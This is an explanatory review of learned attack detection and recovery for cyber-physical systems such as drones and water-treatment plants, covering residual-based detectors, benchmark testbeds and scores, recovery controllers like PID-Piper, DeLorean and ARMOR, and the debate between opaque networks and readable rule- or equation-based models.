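# Black-box deep learning for attack detection and recovery in safety-critical systems: transparency and robustness

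## How a machine detects an attack on its sensors and recovers

A cyber-physical system is a machine or plant in which software reads sensors and drives physical equipment, such as a drone, car, power grid or water works. An industrial control system is one that runs a plant or utility. Attack detection means noticing that someone has tampered with a cyber-physical system. Recovery means bringing the system back to a safe condition, or keeping it in one, once the attack is under way. Equations and hand-written rules can do both jobs, but researchers increasingly use deep learning, which trains neural networks with several layers on recorded data.

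*SoK*, a survey of weaknesses in sensor hardware (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), links incorrect sensor readings, whatever their cause, to factory explosions, airplane crashes and deaths caused by industrial robots. *Recovery from Adversarial Attacks in Cyber-physical Systems* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a deliberate attack, the Stuxnet worm, which came to light in 2010. It infected an estimated 60,000 computers or more and could reprogram the controllers of frequency converters in Iranian nuclear facilities.

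### From a false reading to a harmful action

Nearly all of these machines run the same feedback loop. *SoK* (Bulusu, 2025), a survey of resilience in cyber-physical systems, describes it as follows. At time step k the machine has a true physical state xₖ, which for a drone includes position, speed and tilt. Software cannot observe this state directly, so it relies on a measurement yₖ = h(xₖ, vₖ), where h describes the sensors and vₖ their noise. An estimator combines recent measurements and commands into a best guess of the state, x̂ₖ. The controller compares this guess with a target rₖ and issues a command uₖ = π(x̂ₖ, rₖ), which actuators such as motors, pumps and valves carry out. The state then becomes xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ, wₖ), where f describes the physics of the machine and wₖ disturbances such as wind, and the loop repeats.

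The system is vulnerable because the command depends on the estimate x̂ₖ and never on the true state xₖ. Suppose an attacker makes the level sensor of a nearly full water tank report that the tank is nearly empty. The controller keeps the pump running and the tank overflows, although every component after the sensor has worked as designed. Bulusu calls the false signal a *fault*, the resulting wrong estimate an *error*, and the overflow, where the error breaks a safety requirement, a *failure*.

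An attacker can interfere with a sensor without breaking into any software. *SpecGuard* (Dash, Chan and Pattabiraman, 2024), a paper on drones and rovers, lists attacks that reach sensors through the air: false GPS signals, sound that disturbs a gyroscope, projected images that confuse a motion-tracking camera, and electromagnetic pulses aimed at a magnetometer. Attackers can also target the actuators or rewrite the controller, as Stuxnet did. Many of the recovery methods that Lu and colleagues survey assume a sensor attack, in which the attacker deliberately falsifies what a sensor reports. Others assume an attack on the communication channels, or no particular target.

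Sensor attacks differ in how obvious they are. An overt attack injects a large error that immediately throws the machine off course. A stealthy attack injects a small, controlled error whose effects accumulate, so the machine drifts into danger while each single reading looks plausible.

### How a learned detector raises an alarm

A detector classifies current readings as normal or anomalous. *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection* (Fung, Zeng and Bauer, 2024) describes the common learned design, in which a network takes a window of the most recent readings from every sensor and actuator and predicts the next set. When that set arrives, the software subtracts the prediction from the measurement on each channel to get a residual. It then averages the squared residuals over all channels to get a single score, and raises an alarm if the score is above a fixed threshold.

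A hypothetical drone that should hover at 20 m illustrates both the strength and the weakness of this design. Its detector monitors only the altimeter, and all the numbers here are invented. The last five readings are 20.0, 20.1, 19.9, 20.0 and 20.0 m, and the network predicts 20.0 m for the next. The altimeter then reports 20.2 m, so the residual is 0.2 m and the score, which is the residual squared, is 0.04. If scores in normal flight almost never exceed 0.25 (an error of half a metre), the threshold can be set there, and this reading raises no alarm. If an overt attack then pushes the reading to 35 m, the residual is 15 m and the score is 225, so the detector raises an alarm immediately.

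A stealthy attacker adds a false offset that grows by 0.1 m per reading. The altimeter reports 20.1 m, so the controller lowers the drone by 0.1 m, to a true altitude of 19.9 m. By the next reading the offset is 0.2 m, so the altimeter reports 20.1 m again. The score never passes 0.01. After a hundred such corrections the drone is hovering at 10 m, but the detector has received only readings of 20.1 m because the feedback loop cancels each increase in the offset.

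A detector that also receives the motor commands has more information, because its input includes both a hundred small commands to descend and an altitude reading that never falls. This is one reason to feed all channels into the same network. The drawback is that when the score is an average over 51 channels, one sensor's squared residual has a weight of only 1/51.

Fung and colleagues trained their networks on windows of 50 readings from 80% of the recorded normal operation, then set the threshold at the 99.95th percentile of the error on the remaining 20%. About one normal reading in 2,000 therefore exceeds the threshold. At one reading a second, that is about 43 a day, even when nothing in the plant has changed. A higher threshold would reduce that number but let a stealthy attacker alter the readings more without being detected.

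This training uses no attack data. Training the network on examples labelled "attack" and "normal" would require many recorded attacks, which are rare and reveal little about the next one. Training on normal operation alone is still the usual practice, and *Knowledge-Assisted Multi-Graph Dependency Learning for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) follows it. A detector trained this way can catch an attack that nobody has imagined. However, it measures unfamiliarity rather than malice, so a new pump or an unusual maintenance routine can raise the score just as an intruder can.

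### The recordings that researchers test on

Utilities seldom publish recordings of attacks on themselves, so most of the evidence on detectors for industrial plants comes from a few testbeds where researchers staged the attacks. SWaT (Secure Water Treatment) is a scaled-down, six-stage treatment plant in Singapore that produces five gallons of filtered water a minute, according to Goh, Adepu and colleagues, who presented the data. WADI (Water Distribution) is next to SWaT and can take in its treated water. HAI, from a South Korean institute, couples a boiler, a turbine and a water-treatment rig through a simulator of power generation, so a disturbance in one process reaches the others.

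| Dataset | Channels | Normal operation | Period with attacks | Attacks | Test readings under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT (2015) | 51 | 7 days | 4 days | 41 | 12.1% |
| WADI | 123 | 14 days | 2 days | 15 | 5.8% |
| HAI 23.05 | 86 | 249 hours | 79 hours | 52 | 4.0% |

The channel and attack counts are the makers' own, from iTrust's *Secure Water Treatment (SWaT)* and *Water Distribution (WaDi)* pages and icsdataset's *HAI (HIL-based Augmented ICS) Security Dataset* (2020). The last column follows *System-aware contextual digital twin for ICS anomaly diagnosis* (2026).

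Fung and colleagues measured how far each manipulation in SWaT pushed a channel from its normal average and found shifts ranging from 0.06 to 36 standard deviations. Anyone watching that channel alone would miss the smallest shifts.

Two studies that report results "on SWaT" may not have run the same test. Fung and colleagues count 32 attacks in SWaT, while the maker's list has 41. iTrust reissued WADI after removing readings from periods when the plant was unstable. HAI has four main versions, and icsdataset estimates, from the baseline scores of two competitions, that attacks in the 2022 version are about four times as hard to detect as those in the 2021 version. Recorded attacks also cannot adapt to the detector under test, because they took place before it existed.

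### What the scores measure

Four measures recur in the literature, with precision as an ingredient of one of them. The false-alarm rate is the share of normal moments that the detector flags. Recall is the share of attack moments that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged moments that really belong to an attack. F1 combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

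F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so a poor value in either one lowers it sharply. *SRLR* (2025), a paper on attacks against industrial controllers, reports that a detector named DAGMM had a recall of 1.0 and a precision of 0.16 on a simulated power-grid control task. DAGMM detected every attack, but about five out of six of its flags were false, so its F1 was 0.27.

AUC does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a random moment during an attack gets a higher score than a random normal moment, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A high AUC shows that a good threshold may exist, but not that the engineers found it.

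An F1 score is meaningful only when compared with a baseline, such as a detector that flags every moment. That detector has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the share of moments under attack. Given the shares in the table, it would score an F1 of 0.22 on SWaT, 0.11 on WADI and 0.08 on HAI. A score of 0.3 is therefore weak on SWaT and rather better on HAI.

The rarity of attacks matters even more outside the laboratory. A detector with a recall of 0.8 and a false-alarm rate of 1% has a precision of about 0.92 on SWaT, where 12.1% of test readings are under attack. In a plant where one reading in a thousand is under attack, its precision falls to about 0.07, so about thirteen of every fourteen flags are false alarms. Precision falls even though the recall and false-alarm rate are unchanged, because the plant has far more normal readings for each one under attack.

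Studies also differ in what they count as a successful detection. Fung and colleagues treat an attack as detected if any reading within its labelled period crosses the threshold. A detector that fires once in a twenty-minute attack therefore gets full credit, but it would score poorly on moment-by-moment recall. Both conventions are valid, but their scores should not be compared directly.

### What happens after the alarm

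After detecting an attack, a machine must still act to prevent harm such as a tank overflowing. In a survey of 30 papers, Lu and colleagues define recovery using a condition P that the physical state should satisfy, such as "parked on the shoulder of the road". Recovery starts from a state that does not satisfy P and must later reach one that does. The definition can also require the state to keep satisfying P from then on.

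Their main division is between shallow and deep recovery. Recovery is deep if a dedicated controller takes over. "Deep" here is unrelated to deep learning.

In shallow recovery, the ordinary controller keeps running the machine while other software repairs its input. For example, a car's four wheel-speed sensors should roughly agree on a straight road. If one differs from the rest, the software can give it less weight in the average, or none. If there is no spare sensor, the software can replace the suspect reading with an estimate computed from the last trusted state, the known commands since then, and a model of the machine. That model may itself be a neural network.

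Such repair has limits. For linear systems whose equations are known, one method that Lu and colleagues describe can reconstruct the true state as long as attackers control fewer than half of the sensors, such as two out of five. The accuracy of an estimate also depends on how soon the detector raises the alarm. If the hovering drone's detector fires only after a hundred readings, the "last trusted altitude" may already be false. Some designs therefore store a sliding window of past readings so that they can start from a point before the attack.

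Deep recovery switches to a recovery controller built for emergencies. In one older design, a complex everyday controller runs beside a simple one that engineers have verified (mathematically proved to keep the machine stable under stated conditions). When the complex controller fails, the simple one takes over while the complex one reboots. Other designs respond to an alarm by solving an optimisation problem to find a sequence of commands that keeps the machine in safe states and brings it inside the target.

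These methods need a usable model of the machine. Where none exists, researchers turn to reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, usually in a simulator. At each step the learner observes a state s, takes an action a and receives a number, the reward r. Its policy, written π(a|s), gives the probability of each action in each state. In deep reinforcement learning a neural network computes the policy, and training adjusts the network to increase the expected total

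r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away is worth about 35% of its face value. The expected total from a given state onward is the *value* of that state. A policy can serve as the recovery controller itself, or it can adjust the commands of the ordinary one. Some policies wait for an alarm, and others fly the machine the whole time.

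A reward is an incentive and does not forbid anything. Suppose a drone earns 10 points for reaching its destination and loses 1 point for every second below its minimum altitude. If the only way to arrive is to dive under the limit for three seconds, the drone still earns 7 points, so training will favour the dive. Whoever writes the reward has to express "never go below" as a numerical penalty, and may choose the wrong number.

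### Writing safety limits as formulas

A specification is an explicit written requirement on behaviour, such as a minimum altitude or a geofence, a virtual boundary that a drone must not cross. Engineers often write specifications in signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for requirements on measured signals over time, so that a computer can check them. The two main STL operators are "always" (G) and "eventually" (F), each with an optional time window. For example, G(altitude > 10) requires the drone to stay above 10 m throughout, and F[0, 60](distance to waypoint < 5) requires it to come within 5 m of a waypoint at least once in the next 60 seconds.

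Besides a yes or no, STL gives each signal a satisfaction margin, the signed amount by which the signal meets or breaks the requirement. For a simple condition such as altitude > 10, the margin at one moment is the altitude minus 10. The margin for "always" is the smallest in its time window, because one lapse breaks the requirement, while the margin for "eventually" is the largest, because one success is enough to meet it. For two requirements joined by "and", the margin is the smaller of the two. *Logic-based Resilience Computation of Power Systems Against Frequency Requirements* (2025) sets out these rules in full.

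The sinking drone's true altitude at three moments is 14, 12 and 9 m. Against the requirement "always above 10 m", the margins are 4, 2 and −1 m. The smallest is −1 m, so the flight breaks the requirement by 1 m. For "eventually within 5 m of the waypoint", distances of 20, 9 and 3 m give margins of −15, −4 and 2 m. The largest is 2 m, so the drone meets the requirement with 2 m to spare. *RTAMT* (Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković, 2025), which presents a tool for this kind of monitoring, shows two controllers under the requirement that a signal never exceed 1.1. One passes with a margin of 0.048 and the other fails with a margin of −0.198.

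The STL literature calls this number "robustness". "Satisfaction margin" is clearer when a text also uses "robustness" in its ordinary engineering sense, a model's ability to keep working under attack, noise or changed conditions.

The margin has two limitations during an attack. First, a requirement about the next 60 seconds cannot be fully evaluated until those seconds have passed, so a live monitor must either wait or use only past data. Second, the margin is only as accurate as the signal used to compute it. The spoofed altimeter reads 20.1 m throughout, which gives the drone a comfortable margin of 10.1 when it is actually at 9 m.

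### Three meanings of "black box"

People who call a neural network a black box may be complaining about different things, and the remedies differ as well.

One complaint is that a utility that buys a sealed detector can see its alarms but not its code, parameters or training data. The vendor would fix this by disclosing them.

A model can also be a black box because people cannot understand it even with full access. Fung and colleagues assume an operator who can inspect every input, output and parameter of the detector but still needs help to find out which sensor set off the alarm. One of their networks, which has two layers of 64 units, contains about 66,000 parameters when it reads SWaT's 51 channels. The argument over transparency in safety-critical systems is mostly about models like this, whose outputs engineers can observe but whose reasons they cannot read or check, even when they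 can see every parameter.

In security research, "black box" describes how much the attacker knows about the model. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about it and can only send inputs and see the outputs, while a white-box attacker knows everything, as SC Media's *4 key takeaways from NIST's new guide on AI cyber threats* explains. Dash and colleagues assume a white-box attacker who knows the vehicle's hardware and software. So an attacker can have full knowledge of a detector that is opaque to the operator who depends on it. The attacker does not need to understand the 66,000 numbers, because a computer can use them to search for a false reading that keeps the score low.

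### The dispute

Learned defences are attractive because a plant with a hundred interacting channels is hard to describe with equations or rules, but a network can learn its normal behaviour from a few days of recordings. The objection is that nobody can predict what such a network will do in conditions outside the range of its training. Bulusu writes that learned components are less stable and interpretable than traditional controllers and are sensitive to shifts in their data. In *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, the American and Australian cyber security authorities, CISA and ASD's ACSC, accept that AI can make critical infrastructure more efficient, but warn that models can drift away from the plant they describe and that safety processes can be bypassed.

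Some critics of black boxes want models simple enough for an operator to read, so that the operator can see what caused an alarm. Others care more about a guarantee, either a mathematical proof about the model's behaviour or an independent mechanism that overrides it at the safety limit. Defenders of deep learning can answer that a readable model does not protect a system if it misses attacks, and that a proof covers only the conditions it assumes. Experiments can test much of this, including whether explanations lead operators to the sensor under attack, whether detectors still work when the plant changes or the attacker adapts, and whether a learned controller stays above the minimum altitude when its altimeter gives false readings.

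## The case for learned detectors and recovery controllers

To write a defence by hand, someone must first model the machine it protects. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2017), in *Towards 'Verifying' a Water Treatment System*, report that experts from Singapore's Public Utility Board spent months trying to model SWaT, a water treatment test plant, by hand and failed. SWaT is small, with 25 sensors, 26 actuators and hundreds of lines of control code per stage. But its six tanks interact, chemicals react inside them and dozens of valves control the flow. Advocates of learned defences argue that if experts cannot model a test plant by hand, few utilities will manage it for a real one.

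### Recordings instead of equations

Some of SWaT is easy to model. For example, a tank's level changes at a rate equal to the inflow minus the outflow, divided by the tank's area. Wolsing, Wagner and colleagues observe in *GeCos Replacing Experts* that expert-built detectors may cover little more than such water flows, which gives an attacker room to hide in the rest of the process. Expert-built detectors are also hard to reuse, because two facilities are rarely identical. Small operators can't hire more engineers the way large companies can, but attackers target them too. At a water facility in Texas, tanks overflowed for up to 45 minutes before anyone detected the attack.

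A learned detector can be trained on recordings of normal operation, which a working plant produces all the time, so the scarcity of recorded attacks is no obstacle. Wolsing and colleagues add that such a detector usually learns a model of the whole plant, which makes it harder to evade.

For power grids, the case for learned methods rests partly on computing time. Conventional monitoring solves an optimisation problem over the grid's equations each time it estimates the state, which is slow and requires enough measurements. *AdaptoNet* (Elias, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) describes learned methods as easier to deploy and less computationally demanding. Its basic network took 8 to 17 minutes to train on one graphics processor, for test grids of 30 to 118 buses (the junctions where lines meet). The training data came from a simulator that solves the grid's equations, so learning saved computation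 in operation but still required a model of the grid.

The same qualification applies to most controllers trained by reinforcement learning. *A novel hybrid approach for fault tolerant control of UAVs* argues that nobody can model every condition a drone may meet, but acknowledges that reinforcement learning needs a simulator, which is itself a model. The argument that learning saves modelling work is therefore strongest for detectors in plants with long operating records.

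It also supports learning in general more than neural networks in particular. Wang and colleagues responded to the experts' failure by learning Markov chains from SWaT's logs. These are small diagrams of states with a probability for each transition. Wolsing and colleagues cite the same failure as a reason to use software that fits short, readable equations to the data. The case for deep learning also depends on the assumption that the relationships are too complex for any form an engineer would choose in advance.

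### Non-linear physics and tight thresholds

Akowuah, Prasad and colleagues argue in *Recovery-by-Learning* that a network can approximate a vehicle's physics by learning how its sensor readings move together, because physical laws indirectly constrain those readings. When a driver brakes, for example, engine speed, wheel speed and GPS speed all fall. If an attacker falsifies the wheel-speed reading, the network can estimate the true value from past readings of all three sensors. The design combines a convolutional network, which picks out short-term patterns, with a recurrent network, which carries information across longer periods, and a simple linear predictor.

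A second version of the argument concerns the alarm threshold. Drones are non-linear, meaning that doubling a command does not simply double its effect. A linear model therefore mispredicts some normal manoeuvres, and engineers must raise the threshold to avoid false alarms. As an invented example, suppose that in normal flight a linear model is sometimes wrong by 5 degrees of tilt and a neural network by only 1 degree. A stealthy attacker could then falsify the tilt by almost 5 degrees without raising an alarm if the detector uses the linear model, but by only about 1 degree if it uses the network. In *PID-Piper*, Dash, Li and colleagues (2021) make this argument for their recovery system and report that it reduced the impact of stealthy attacks by a factor of seven compared with the next best technique.

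### Detectors that learn how components interact

A network that reads all channels as one flat list has to learn which components affect which others, whereas a graph detector is given this information at the start. Feng and Nekouei (2026), in *Graph-Native Attention Acceleration for Attack Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems*, apply a graph detector to a building's heating, ventilation and air-conditioning system. Every sensor, controller and actuator is a node, and an edge joins two nodes if one sends messages to the other or affects it physically. Engineers supply this graph, and the network learns how much attention to give each of a node's neighbours.

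Each node i starts with a list of numbers hᵢ, such as a sensor's measurements. For every neighbour j, a learned function of the two nodes' lists gives a score eᵢⱼ. The network then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1 and uses them to update the node:

αᵢⱼ = exp(eᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(eᵢₖ)

hᵢ′ = σ(Σⱼ αᵢⱼ W hⱼ)

Here W is a learned matrix and σ is a simple non-linear function. If a temperature sensor has three neighbours with scores of 2, 1 and 0, their weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The scores depend on current readings, so the weights change as the building's condition changes. Each further layer repeats the update and carries information one more step through the graph. After the last layer, the network outputs each node's probability of being under attack.

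Transformers, the networks behind large language models, use a similar weighting but compute a score for every pair of elements. With 1,536 nodes that is about 2.4 million pairs, which can delay an alarm. Feng and Nekouei's layer, GraphGHHA, instead uses a local unit that computes scores for a limited number of graph neighbours and a global unit that mixes information from all nodes. The global unit uses a matrix product that takes less computation and never forms the full table of pairs. Two learned gates set how much each unit contributes. At 1,536 nodes, GraphGHHA cut the computing delay by 89.3% compared with standard graph attention, while F1 fell from 0.984 to 0.982.

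The local unit gains speed by keeping only the first neighbours in a fixed numbering order, so it may discard an important one. Feng and Nekouei trained the detector on injected attacks, labelled as attacks on sensors, actuators or controllers. Its F1 score is therefore weak evidence of how well it detects other kinds of attack, even setting aside the wider doubts about benchmark scores.

### Why recovery cannot wait for a person

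A drone can crash almost immediately after an attack, while a water works operator may have minutes to respond. Choi, Kate and colleagues (2020), in *Software-based Realtime Recovery from Sensor Attacks on Robotic Vehicles*, simulated an acoustic attack on the gyroscopes of a real quadrotor. The false readings showed the drone rolling at 0.8 radians per second, so the controller commanded an equal roll in the opposite direction, and the drone turned over and crashed. Critical sensors in such vehicles deliver a reading every 2.5 milliseconds, and the controller acts on each one.

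Many drones can land automatically instead of trying to recover in flight. Dash, Karimibiuki and colleagues (2022) point out in *Diagnosis-guided Attack Recovery for Securing Robotic Vehicles from Sensor Deception Attacks* that the drone may then come down in a dangerous place or in the attacker's hands. They conclude that the vehicle has to keep flying on whatever information is still reliable.

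### Recovery systems before 2024

Choi and colleagues built *software sensors*, programs that predict what each physical sensor should report. They took standard equations for the type of vehicle and fitted the unknown coefficients to logs of normal operation, so the method learns from data but uses no neural network. When a physical sensor differs from its software counterpart by more than a threshold, the software reading replaces it. The system recovered from every attack in tests on six real and simulated vehicles. Its predictions drift as small errors accumulate. In normal flight the software corrects them against the real sensors, but it cannot do this during an attack, so the replacement works only for a limited time.

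In *Learn-to-Recover*, Fei, Tu and colleagues instead used reinforcement learning to train a policy that handles faults and attacks on both sensors and actuators. The policy runs alongside the drone's stabilising controller throughout the flight. It needs no detector, so a late alarm cannot delay it. But this means a neural network influences the commands even when nothing is wrong.

PID-Piper uses a neural network as a backup to a drone's usual controller. Most drones use a PID controller, which corrects for the present error, the accumulated error and the rate of change. Dash and colleagues showed that it overreacts to false data. On a straight flight, a GPS attack that produced position errors of at most 0.2 m made the roll angle swing between −10 and 20 degrees. They trained an LSTM, a network with a memory of earlier inputs, to predict the PID controller's commands during attack-free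 missions, using only 24 missions per vehicle. Removing inputs that amplified one another's errors reduced the network's average roll error under attack from 5.85 degrees to 0.86, compared with 8.09 degrees for the PID controller.

A monitor adds up the disagreement between the network's command y_ML and the PID controller's command y_PID:

S(t+1) = S(t) + |y_ML − y_PID| − b

The allowance b stops brief, normal differences from building up. When S exceeds a threshold, the network takes control until the two commands agree again.

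PID-Piper completed 83% of missions under overt attack without a crash, compared with 13% for software sensors. The comparison somewhat favors PID-Piper because the test counted completed missions, whereas software sensors are designed to prevent a crash and hold the vehicle until a person intervenes. Dash and colleagues also had to rebuild the older system because its code was not public.

UnRocker, a more specialised design, is software designed to counter sound attacks on drones' motion sensors (Jeong, Kim and colleagues, 2023). *Un-Rocking Drones*, the paper that presents it, notes that shielding, new circuits and changes to the sampling rate all require hardware modification. The paper attributes part of the problem to small variations in when the drone reads its sensors. These variations spread the false vibration into the frequencies that the flight controller uses, where the usual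 filter cannot remove it. UnRocker treats the vibration as noise and passes the signal through a denoising autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct a clean signal from a corrupted one. The ordinary controller then uses the cleaned readings, without any additional sensor.

Model-based systems such as software sensors and PID-Piper become less accurate when an attacker falsifies several sensors at once. Other methods avoid the corrupted readings by ignoring every sensor after an alarm, but this can be dangerous too. In one test of such a method, a drone climbed to 18 m instead of 10 m after an attack on two of its five types of sensor, because the recovery controller had no current altitude reading.

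DeLorean, built by Dash, Karimibiuki and colleagues, removes only the sensors under attack. For each physical state, such as altitude or roll, it computes the change between consecutive readings and compares it with a limit δ. The limit is the median change in attack-free missions plus a multiple of the standard deviation. If the change exceeds δ in two successive pairs of readings, a factor graph, which links each error to its possible cause, marks that state as malicious, which identifies the sensor. DeLorean then estimates that state from stored attack-free data and a fitted vehicle model, while the healthy sensors supply the rest.

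In tests on four real and two simulated vehicles, DeLorean identified 96% of the sensors under attack, with a false-positive rate of 5%, and recovered the vehicle in 93% of cases. It is only partly learned, since the team fitted the vehicle model and the limits to data but wrote the diagnostic rule by hand. An engineer can read that rule, so DeLorean is evidence that recovery does not always require an opaque model. Like the four systems before it, DeLorean does not enforce written safety limits, as Dash and colleagues note in their later work on SpecGuard.

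### How ARMOR represents an attack

Reinforcement learning can produce a controller that copes with false readings if its training includes attacks. The usual method, adversarial training, trains the controller against a second policy that learns to disrupt it. This is slow, and the resulting controller may handle only the attack patterns used in training. *ARMOR* (Dash, Chan and colleagues, 2025) proposes a different method for drones. A simulator contains information that no real drone has: which sensor is under attack, how strong the attack is and how long it lasts. ARMOR uses this information in training, then trains a second network to work without it.

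In the first stage, a *teacher encoder* receives the drone's apparent state (position, velocity, orientation and rotation rates) together with the facts of the attack. A typical entry might record that the GPS is under attack, with a false offset of −5 m in one direction, for 10 time units. The encoder compresses all this into a summary of 20 numbers, the *latent representation*, which also carries a measure of its own uncertainty. The training minimises

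L_teacher = L_recon + L_KL + L_attack

The first term penalises summaries from which another network cannot rebuild the input. The second keeps the summaries close to a standard normal distribution, which prevents them from simply memorising the training cases. The third penalises wrong predictions of the type of attack, so the summaries have to record what the attacker is doing.

A control policy learns to fly the drone from this summary alone. Its reward rises as the drone approaches its goal and falls with large movements, tilt and abrupt changes of command. The policy never receives the raw readings, so it cannot rely directly on a false one.

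A real drone cannot supply the facts of an attack, so the second stage trains a *student encoder*, an LSTM that reads only the last 200 steps of the drone's apparent state. It minimises

L_student = ‖l − l̄‖² + ‖a(l) − a(l̄)‖² + L_attack

where l̄ is the teacher's summary, l the student's, and a(·) the command that the policy issues for each. The student thus learns to produce a similar summary and, separately, one that leads to the same action. In flight, the student replaces the teacher and the policy stays unchanged.

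The history helps against stealthy attacks. If the GPS shows a steady drift that does not fit the drone's velocity and tilt, the student can encode the drift as an attack and the policy can discount it.

Dash and colleagues compared ARMOR with RARL, which is a form of adversarial training, and with HRP, which uses a learned policy in unsafe zones and a conventional controller elsewhere. Each cell below gives the share of runs that succeeded, then the share that crashed.

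| Sensor under attack | HRP | RARL | ARMOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPS | 40%, 50% | 82%, 0% | 87%, 0% |
| Gyroscope | 32%, 60% | 78%, 0% | 83%, 0% |
| Accelerometer | 30%, 50% | 80%, 0% | 83%, 0% |
| Magnetometer | 62%, 15% | 92%, 0% | 94%, 0% |
| Optical flow | 46%, 30% | 83%, 0% | 90%, 0% |
| GPS, stealthy attack | 58.5%, 22% | 63.2%, 18.4% | 80.7%, 0% |

ARMOR improved on adversarial training by only 2 to 7 percentage points against familiar overt attacks, but it needed about half as many training steps to reach a similar reward. The gap was much wider for stealthy attacks, where RARL crashed in nearly a fifth of runs and ARMOR in none.

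ARMOR's advantage over RARL is even larger for attacks that were absent from training. After training only on GPS attacks, ARMOR succeeded in 60% of runs under a gyroscope attack and never crashed, while RARL never succeeded and crashed in 60%. After training only on gyroscope attacks, ARMOR succeeded in 70% of runs under a GPS attack and RARL in 5%. When the unfamiliar attack hit two sensors together, ARMOR's success rate fell to between 50% and 55%, with crashes in 8% to 10% of runs. These results partly counter the complaint that a learned controller can handle only its training examples, but an operator would hardly accept a one-in-two chance of completing the mission.

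All the tests used one model of quadcopter in one simulator. A run counted as a success if the drone finished within 5 m of its goal, which is generous where buildings are close. Under stealthy attack the drone stayed in the air, but the attacker still moved it. Its average distance from its ideal position was 3.2 m, compared with 0.1 m under the overt GPS attack.

### The price in opacity

Researchers who build these systems accept many of their critics' objections. Feng and Nekouei agree that older detectors based on rules and residuals are easier to interpret, but argue that they often raise false alarms when conditions vary. *A novel hybrid approach for fault tolerant control of UAVs* acknowledges that learned controllers lack stability guarantees, which limits their real-world use. It addresses this by having the learned part adjust conventional controllers, whose stability it can prove.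 Dash and colleagues leave safety guarantees for ARMOR to future work.

Opaque models can also fail in ways that their normal scores do not show. Elias and colleagues tested a standard learned detector of power-line failures on four grids, where its F1 was between 0.89 and 0.99. They then simulated an attacker who blocks all measurements from a tenth of the buses and cuts a line in the same area. F1 fell below 0.12 because the software replaced the missing values with zeros, which the network could not distinguish from real readings. A second network that also receives a list of the missing measurements scored above 0.81, but only after the researchers had identified the weakness and trained the network to handle it.

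Defenders of learning accept these drawbacks partly because the realistic alternative may be an incomplete model or none at all. They can also limit how much the network controls. PID-Piper leaves the ordinary controller in charge until the alarm, and adding it required changing fewer than 100 lines of each vehicle's autopilot software. The strongest argument for learning is that when a controller has to respond within milliseconds, no person can read an explanation in time to use it. A model that recovers more often then seems preferable to one that is easier to understand.

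That reasoning applies better to drones than to waterworks. A tank takes minutes to overflow, so an operator has time to act on an alarm if they can work out which of 51 channels caused it.

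## The case for models that operators can read

Advocates of readable models argue that a detector should itself show the operator which sensor to distrust. They want its model to consist of equations or rules that an engineer can check line by line, before the detector goes into service and after an alarm.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, makes the general case for models that people can read, mostly with examples from criminal justice and medicine. The usual remedy for an opaque model is a second model that explains its outputs. Rudin objects that such an explanation must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the original in every case would make the original unnecessary. If the two agree 90% of the time, a user cannot tell whether the present case belongs to the other 10%. Anyone looking for a fault also has to troubleshoot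 two models instead of one. Rudin proposes constraining the form of the model from the start, for example by allowing it only a few terms or requiring it to be consistent with known physics.

Rudin calls it a myth that simpler models are less accurate on structured data with meaningful features, a description that fits tank levels and flow rates. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Reading the models led to larger gains because it exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data arose. However, these results come from maintenance records and may not carry over to a detector, which has to follow a physical process from second to second.

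CISA and ASD's ACSC are more cautious. They warn that a lack of explainability can make recovery longer and troubleshooting harder, and they advise operators to explore interpretable models or explanatory tools "where possible". They also tell operators to consider whether an established technology would do the job before adopting a more complex one.

### Rules and equations written by hand

Readable detectors are not new. Many of them check *invariants*, which are conditions that must hold whenever a plant is in a given state. Adepu and Mathur (2018), in *Assessing the Effectiveness of Attack Detection at a Hackfest*, describe Water Defense, a detector for SWaT that uses two kinds. Some invariants apply only in certain states. If the inlet valve is open, for instance, the flow meter behind it must show a flow. Others apply all the time, such as the physical equation for a tank:

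x(k+1) = x(k) + α(inflow − outflow)

Here x is the water level at step k, and α converts a flow into a change of level using the tank's dimensions. The software averages the gap between the estimated and reported levels over several readings, and raises an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold the engineers found by experiment.

An engineer can read every line of such a detector but also has to write it. *Towards Learning and Verifying Invariants of Cyber-Physical Systems by Code Mutation*, a 2016 paper on SWaT, notes that people typically derive invariants by hand from the laws of physics and their knowledge of the plant. To cover all six stages of SWaT, Adepu and Mathur had to write the rules, code them and install the code in six controllers. They wrote several more rules after teams of invited attackers tested the system in 2016. A full physics-based model takes even more work because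 someone has to supply equations and parameters for the whole process, which the experts from Singapore's Public Utility Board were unable to do.

Language models can write some of the rules. *INVARLLM* (2024) gave the documentation of SWaT and WADI to five models, all since superseded, and collected 80 distinct candidate rules for SWaT and 74 for WADI. No single model proposed more than 40 for SWaT. The candidates were hypotheses, so the method needed a further step to check which ones described the real plant.

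### How GeCo finds its equations

GeCo, which Wolsing and colleagues presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025, automates the expert's work but keeps the result in the form an expert would use. It needs a recording of normal operation with readings at regular intervals. For each sensor or actuator i, it looks for an equation that predicts the next value:

x̂ᵢ(t) = aᵢ · xᵢ(t−1) + B(t−1)

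The number aᵢ describes what the value does if left alone. It is 1 for a tank level, which stays where it is, and less than 1 for the temperature of a hot tank, which falls. B is the influence of other channels. GeCo has two built-in templates for it, a sum and a product, each with up to three channels u₁, u₂ and u₃:

B = b₀ + b₁u₁ + b₂u₂ + b₃u₃

B = b₀ + (b₁u₁)(b₂u₂)(b₃u₃)

GeCo trains by trying every possible combination of template and channels. For each combination, it uses least squares to fit a and b to the recorded values, then it keeps the equation with the lowest mean squared error. With SWaT's 48 usable channels, that means about 37,000 candidate equations for each channel and 1.77 million in total.

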